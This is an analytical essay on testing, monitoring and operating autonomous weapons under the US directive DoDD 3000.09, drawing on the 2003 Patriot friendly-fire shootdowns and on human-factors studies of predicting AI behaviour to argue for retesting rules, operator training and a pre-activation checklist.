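*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, is the U.S. Department of Defense's directive and the main American rule on testing autonomous weapons. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. It must also show that the weapon keeps its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend, and is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.

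The directive's phrase "function as anticipated" comes close to a predictability requirement, but the directive sets no error rate. The standard of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. Minimising failure means reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. One senior official must oversee research into minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Like the Geneva drafts, the directive leaves others to set the number, but it names officials who must answer for the result.

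Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review but must still pass the tests. They include weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile or drone attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the testing requirements. By law, the department must notify the defence committees of the U.S. Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

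NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but nearly two weeks later Defense News still cited the 2023 version as the department's rule. NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, but at "appropriate classification levels", so outsiders may never see some of them.

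Projects may not follow such policies closely. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small compared with the department's more than 300 such projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, a team that has not decided whether to monitor its system cannot say how it will learn that its test results no longer hold.

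### When a change voids the evidence

A test result applies only to the version of the weapon tested and the conditions of the test. The 2023 directive requires further testing after any change made since the initial operational tests, to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. If the change adds a new operating state, or mode, testers may have to examine the weapon's behaviour in that state. If it alters how the weapon moves between states, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

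A new senior review has a higher threshold. The review is needed when the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. Under the counter-drone memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk.

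The directive's list is sound because it includes changes in the enemy and the surroundings as well as the software, and a weapon can need new tests even when its code has not changed. But people may read "substantially" as referring to the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its effects in learned software. Retraining a recognition program on a few hundred extra pictures is a small change, but it may alter how the program classifies vehicles that were not in those pictures.

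The word "material" rightly makes review depend on risk, but often nobody knows whether a change creates a new risk until someone tests it. A team that expects no new risk will therefore skip the review that might have found one.

The memo also directs approvers to reuse test results when commanders face "the same threat". This saves work when the surroundings also match. If they do not, the results may be misleading, because the people beneath the same drone's debris would be very different at a desert base and at a city airport.

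A better trigger for retesting is a change to anything that a claim in the test record depends on, such as the software version, the camera, the list of vehicles or the range of weather. However small the change, the evidence for that claim is no longer valid until new tests restore it, but the evidence for other claims is unaffected. For example, a new recognition program invalidates the figure of one in 20,000 but not the tests of a shot counter that runs on a separate device. Security patches that demonstrably cannot affect any claim need no new trials.

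Staging a fresh year of encounters for every new version would be unaffordable. Testers can instead record the sensor data from the original 60,000 encounters and run each new version on the recordings, which may take only hours. Developers should not see the recordings, or they may tune the software to them. Each round should also add new encounters, because the old ones cannot include this year's vehicles or the enemy's latest decoys.

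Testers also need to know which version they are testing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams using AI tools to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It also requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A reviewer can catch mistakes in ordinary code by reading it, but can learn little from the code of a retrained recognition program about which vehicles it will now confuse. Review therefore cannot replace running the program on the recordings.

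If a weapon learns while in use and changes every day, the test evidence goes out of date every day. The practical alternative is to collect data in the field, retrain the software at a base, test the new version and only then install it. This slows updates, which can matter against an enemy who changes tactics weekly. The directive also requires speed, since tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A force that wants frequent updates therefore needs fast testing as much as fast programmers.

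### Signs that a prediction has failed

Before fielding a weapon, the officials who approve it must verify under the 2023 directive that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. The clearest sign of a failed prediction is a wrong strike, but others may come earlier:

- Operators cancel more attacks than they did in the trials.
- The weapon meets many more protected people or objects than the commander assumed, say 50 on a mission instead of 20.
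- Its sensors report kinds of object that the tests did not include.
- It refuses to fire far more or far less often than expected.
- Two aircraft with the same software make the same mistake.
- The enemy has recovered one of the weapons or begun to use a new decoy.
- The weapon does something harmless that nobody can account for.

A single wrong strike does not prove that the tolerance was wrong. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one wrong strike in the first 100 is still about 10 per cent, while the chance of two or more is only about one in 200. But the force should not wait for a second, because the first may be the first result of a fault that every aircraft shares. It should ground that version in those conditions at once, warn every unit that uses it, and preserve the logs.

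The next step depends on the cause. If investigators find that the software fails in snow, the force can stop using the weapon in snow and keep flying it on clear days. Engineers can also correct a software fault, and the new version then goes back to testing. If nobody can find the cause, the force no longer has grounds to predict how the weapon will behave, and the weapon should fly again only after testers have repeated the trials in the conditions of the strike. The legal reviewers should see the findings in every case.

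These checks depend on someone noticing when a strike goes wrong. A Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found that a platform for managing civilian harm data had lost its funding and that a senior steering committee on the subject had stopped meeting, according to Defense News. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians.

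The department nonetheless plans to rely more on evidence from combat. Competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which autonomous systems it expands, according to an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat offers the most realistic conditions, but a unit usually finds out whether it destroyed the launcher before it finds out who was in the car behind it. If investigators hear of only one wrong strike in five, 3,000 missions without a reported error show only that the true error rate is probably below five in 1,000, which is five times the tolerance.

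## Making the weapon predictable to the person who uses it

Testers can know a weapon well while its crew knows little about it, as happened with Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify the aircraft and missiles it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it, according to the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

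### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists several causes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles had to cover the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq had, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of this. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew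 had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It estimated that they had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds.

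Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before firing. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference in April produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead. US Central Command instead concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

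In the first case, the crew needed to know that a friendly aircraft could match the profile of a missile. In the second, on Hawley's account, the director needed to know, or remember, how the weapons would respond to an order. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

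In trusting the system, the crews also ignored how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft, even though the two shootdowns amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties.

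The British inquiry led to recommendations for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. The US Army later changed the software and tried out a new command post, but Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent in tests of the changes. By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's classifications and their training included similar incidents, but the training was not much longer than before.

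### What the operator has to know

What operators need to know about a behaviour depends on whether it must be predictable case by case, must stay within bounds, or can vary freely. The table uses the two aircraft that search farmland for air-defence launchers, with invented test results.

| Class of behaviour | What the operator must know | What the instructions might say |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case | The tested conditions, and the mistakes the weapon makes in them | "Tested in daylight and dry weather. Not tested in snow. At dusk it has taken combine harvesters for launchers." |
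| Within bounds | The limit, and what the weapon does when it reaches it | "Each aircraft fires at most two missiles, then returns to base." |
| Free to vary | That the variation is normal | "The aircraft may double back or circle. This is not a fault." |

The last row matters because an operator who mistakes harmless circling for a malfunction may cancel a good attack or get used to ignoring odd behaviour.

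Operators also need to be able to tell when the weapon is malfunctioning. In the article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby wants testers to assess whether a system will consistently notify its operator when it is not working as designed, whether the cause is a manufacturing fault, corrupted software or hacking. This is worth requiring, but such warnings can fail too, as the Tornado's transponder shows. The operator therefore needs some information from outside the weapon, such as a flight schedule that shows a friendly aircraft where the screen shows a missile.

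An error rate per encounter is of little use to a commander who does not know how common real targets are. Suppose the two aircraft just meet their tolerance of one wrong strike in 1,000 missions. If they also find and destroy one launcher per mission, about one strike in 1,000 is wrong. If the enemy has so few launchers left that the aircraft find and destroy only one every 100 missions, they will make ten correct strikes and one wrong one in 1,000 missions. One strike in eleven is then wrong, although the software has not changed. The commander should therefore know the expected share of wrong strikes as well as the error rate, and recalculate that share as targets become scarce.

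Boothby argues that commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful to use, within the limits set by the legal review and the instructions for use. The force must therefore state those limits completely, because a commander cannot allow for a failure that testers found but left out of the instructions.

Success can also lead people to ignore limits. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. The system then seemed to do well in that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. Crews should hear about near misses as well as successes, so that they base their predictions on the weapon's full record.

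### How well people predict machines

Experiments on how people predict and rely on AI suggest that giving them information isn't enough. The recent experiments described here were done in civilian settings, so they are only a rough guide to what soldiers would do.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people 20 examples of how a simple program labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good" positive. The participants then predicted its labels for new sentences and rated how predictable it felt. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the labels (r = 0.05). Adding random noise to the program made it harder to predict, but people did not rate the noisy versions as less predictable. In an analysis that allowed for other factors, people who found the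 program more predictable were somewhat better at predicting its labels, while those who trusted it more were worse.

People can also predict the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted how strongly a chatbot would show various traits under instructions they had given it. Their predictions for empathy correlated well with the measured trait (r = 0.683), but they consistently misjudged how strongly the chatbot would show the traits overall. An operator who knows that fog makes a weapon perform worse, but not by how much, cannot tell whether the weapon still meets its tolerance.

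Training can help operators predict a weapon's errors, but it can also make some of their predictions worse. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people which kinds of exam question a language model tends to get wrong. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large (Cohen's d of 0.88). Because all 20 took the lesson and saw the same questions twice, some of the gain may have come from practice. They also got worse on some subjects. Their accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because they applied the warnings to questions that did not clearly fit them. An operator who has learned that the software confuses coaches with launchers could start to expect the same mistake with fuel tankers. Each warning should therefore come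 with examples of what it does not cover.

Practice with the system itself also seems useful. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who had AI assistance while learning to diagnose cancer later judged better when to follow the AI and when to override it. Patriot crews had lacked such practice. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill in tracking everything in the air. The Army's own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board wanted training to include confusing scenarios and surprises, according to Hawley.

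The evidence for confidence displays is weaker. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which people trusted an AI's income predictions more when it showed higher confidence, but there was no evidence that their decisions were more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), with about 200 participants, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. A display that reads "launcher, 97 per cent" may therefore make operators more willing to fire without improving their judgement of when to fire. A force should show the figure only if tests in the same conditions have found that the software is right about 97 per cent of the time when it displays 97.

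A force should test its operators' predictions instead of asking whether they understand the weapon, since feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. It can show each operator recorded scenes, ask what the weapon will do, and compare the answers with what the weapon did. The scenes must include many known errors. If the software errs once in 20,000 encounters, an operator who knows nothing about its faults and always predicts that it will be right will score almost 100 per cent on ordinary scenes, but only 50 per cent if half the scenes are errors.

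### Whether the operator needs an explanation

States argued in Geneva over whether weapons must be "explainable", and scholars disagree too. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and van Engers argue that armies most want automation for complex tasks in changing surroundings, which pushes designers towards opaque models, whose workings people cannot follow. IHL does not regulate opacity directly, but they conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate IHL because people could not adequately foresee what such a weapon would do or explain what it did. They urge states to make models interpretable during development, even though this may reduce performance.

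Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that users mainly need predictability. A soldier who knows when a weapon will work and when it won't can use it lawfully without knowing why, just as a soldier need not be able to design or repair it. Explanations are valuable mainly to designers and people who investigate unexpected behaviour. He adds that armies may treat explainability as a formality and trust a weapon too much because it came with an explanation. He would rather invest in close teamwork between soldiers and their machines, which he compares to work with animals in combat.

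Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, insist that defence organisations must know what is happening "under the hood". They worry mainly about procurement, since companies often keep their methods secret and promise more than their systems can do. They suggest that firms could keep a system closed to the market but let trusted governments audit it. They concede that explainability often degrades when the data change in object detection, which armies use to recognise targets. Explanations may therefore be least dependable in new conditions, when an operator would most want them. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that some explanation methods only approximate a complex model with a simpler one, which some scholars call "ersatz understanding".

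Boothby asks whether good test results could substitute for an explanation. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to require more of it where a mistake would do more harm. On this view, an unexplained system could be acceptable for some uses.

The experiments favour Wood's view of users. Schuff and colleagues showed some participants charts of the words that had led a program to each label. The type of chart affected how predictable people found the program, but the charts did not help them predict it. The explanations were exact, because the researchers had chosen a program simple enough to explain fully. However, the groups of about 25 people may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 per cent after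 seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

An explanation of how the software works adds little to the operator's predictions in conditions that testers have covered well. If the software has classified 60,000 vehicles in dry daylight without a mistake, explaining how it did so will not change what the operator expects of the next one in the same conditions. Kwik and van Engers's concern about foresight is therefore weakest in well-tested conditions, though investigators will still need logs after a wrong strike.

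An exact explanation of how a weapon works could be valuable in conditions where it has no test record. Engineers can say, for example, that a munition matching radar signals against a list will attack any transmitter that sends a listed signal, including models nobody has tested. Explanations of learned programs are usually only approximate. A sensible rule is to use an approximate explanation only to restrict a weapon's use, never to extend it. Suppose an analysis suggests that the software recognises targets by long tubes on the back of a lorry. A commander who knows that timber lorries use a road then has a reason to exclude that road, even if nobody has tested the software on timber lorries. But if the software is untested in snow, the rule would not let the commander send the aircraft out in snow by reasoning that tubes look much the same there.

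Operators also benefit from knowing why a limit exists. A crew that knows why Patriot's automatic mode is risky in crowded airspace may be less likely to use it there after a few successes.

### When there is no time to intervene

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. Hawley traces the Patriot crews' automation bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, and to a practice of putting inexperienced people in key positions. Boredom also contributes. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

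Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Douer and Meyer point out that supervisors may also have no independent information with which to check the machine. Such a supervisor can become what other researchers call a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they could hardly have prevented. The reprimand recommended for the tactical director looks like an example.

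The less time an operator will have to intervene, the more they must be able to predict before activating the weapon. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to look at a picture of the target, decide and send a stop command. If the weapon shows each target 60 seconds before it fires, the operator has time to check whether the vehicle is a coach and whether anyone is standing nearby. With only 10 seconds, the operator can check neither, so the commander must know beforehand that no coaches will use the road while the weapon is active, or keep the weapon away from it.

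The same applies to rules for doubtful cases. A crew with ten seconds left has no time to work out whether a fast-descending object might be a friendly aircraft, but planners can do so the day before. The British inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. Both measures depend on somebody predicting the battery's behaviour and telling the people who plan flights.

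### A check before activation

Before activating an autonomous weapon, the operator and the commander should be able to answer these questions without looking them up:

1. Is this the tested software version, and do today's light, weather, terrain and likely enemy deception fall within the tested conditions?
2. What will the weapon treat as a target, what has it mistaken for one, and will any of those things be here?
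3. Who else will pass through the area while the weapon is active, including our own side?
4. What mode is it in, and what will it do when I give the next order?
5. What is the worst strike it could reasonably be expected to make, and has the commander judged that strike lawful?
6. How many seconds will I have to stop it, and how many do I need? If I have too few, would I activate it without a stop command?
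7. What will it do if the link fails, and when does its authorisation expire?
8. Has it done anything since its last use that nobody can account for?

The Patriot crews of 2003 could hardly have answered the second question, because they had not received the test findings. If someone had asked the fourth question before the order to bring the launchers to ready, the tactical director might have realised that the order would make the launchers fire.

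An operator who says "I think so" doesn't know the answer. If nobody knows the answer, or if it is unfavourable, the commander should first try to change the situation. A smaller area may exclude the timber lorries, and a shorter flight may end before the farmers return. If no such change helps, the commander should not activate the weapon.

Crews that defend a ship or a base should answer the eight questions at the start of each watch, and again whenever the mode, the software, the weather or the air traffic changes, because they cannot go through them when a missile is ten seconds away.

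Refusing to activate a weapon usually lets a target escape in an attack, but in defence it may lead to deaths. After the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire on its own, getting permission often took longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Before switching off such a defence entirely, a commander should consider using automatic mode only in sectors and at hours without friendly or civilian flights, or having a person approve each shot where there is time. A force should also put the eight questions to its crews in exercises, long before they deploy, so that it has time to resolve any they cannot answer.
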